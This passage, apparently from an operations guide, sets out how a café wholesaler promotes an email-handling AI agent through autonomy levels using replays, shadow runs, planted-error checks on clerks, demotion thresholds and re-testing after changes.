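| To 0: sort | Replay of 3,750 messages, plus an enriched sample in which every legal notice and bank-details request reaches a person in all ten runs; one full-length session on a copy of the mailbox | One such message filed as routine |
| To 1: draft order-status replies | Replay of 1,500 messages with no serious failures and at most 20 ordinary errors; 20-day shadow run that matches the replay's forecast | Errors in more than 5% of a week's drafts |
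| To 2: send them | 1,600 drafts with no serious failures and at most 2% ordinary errors, after correcting for those that clerks missed; then a staged release | One serious failure, or six wrong replies in a weekly sample of 100 |
| To 3: pay small refunds | Replay of past refund requests with the real ceiling code in a sandbox; 60 working days of refunds that a clerk approves | One refund to the wrong café, or an attempt to exceed the ceiling |

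Suppose a manager is considering version 7 of the agent for level 2. In the replay, it had no serious failures and made 14 ordinary errors in 1,500 messages, a rate that predicts about 15 in a shadow run of 1,600. It made 19 in the shadow run, and chance could explain the difference. At level 1, clerks then corrected 12 errors in 1,600 drafts. They also caught 30 of 40 planted errors, so if they caught the same three-quarters of the agent's own errors, the estimated total is 16, or 1% of drafts. The manager approves the promotion for order-status mail only, starting with 10% of cafés, and records the model, instructions, tools and the date of the next review.

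A clerk checks 20 sent replies a day, which gives a weekly sample of 100. An agent that gets 2% of replies wrong will have six or more errors in the sample about one week in 65, while one that gets 8% wrong will have that many about four weeks in five.

The rule on serious failures is much stricter. Even an agent with a serious failure rate of 0.1%, well within the limit, would fail seriously every 12 or 13 working days, so the rule will sometimes demote an agent that deserved its promotion. Clerks then spend about 80 minutes a day on approvals until someone finds the cause. If the fix changes the agent, the new version has to qualify again.

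Some changes also call for a new replay when nothing has gone wrong:

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model | The full replay and enriched sample, with the old version on the same messages; a new check of the judge; a short shadow run |
| New instructions | The full replay on messages that staff didn't use to write them, and the enriched sample |
| New or altered tool | Every category in which the agent can call it, including the tool's own limits in the sandbox |
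| New policy | The affected categories, with an answer key that follows the new rule |
| New carrier, or much more mail | The affected categories on recent messages; a full-length session if the mailbox has outgrown the last one |

The current version can keep working while the wholesaler tests a new model or new instructions. A policy change is more urgent because the current version may be wrong from the first day. If the wholesaler raises the photo threshold on a Monday, the agent should go back to drafting refund replies for approval that morning, until it passes a replay under the new threshold.
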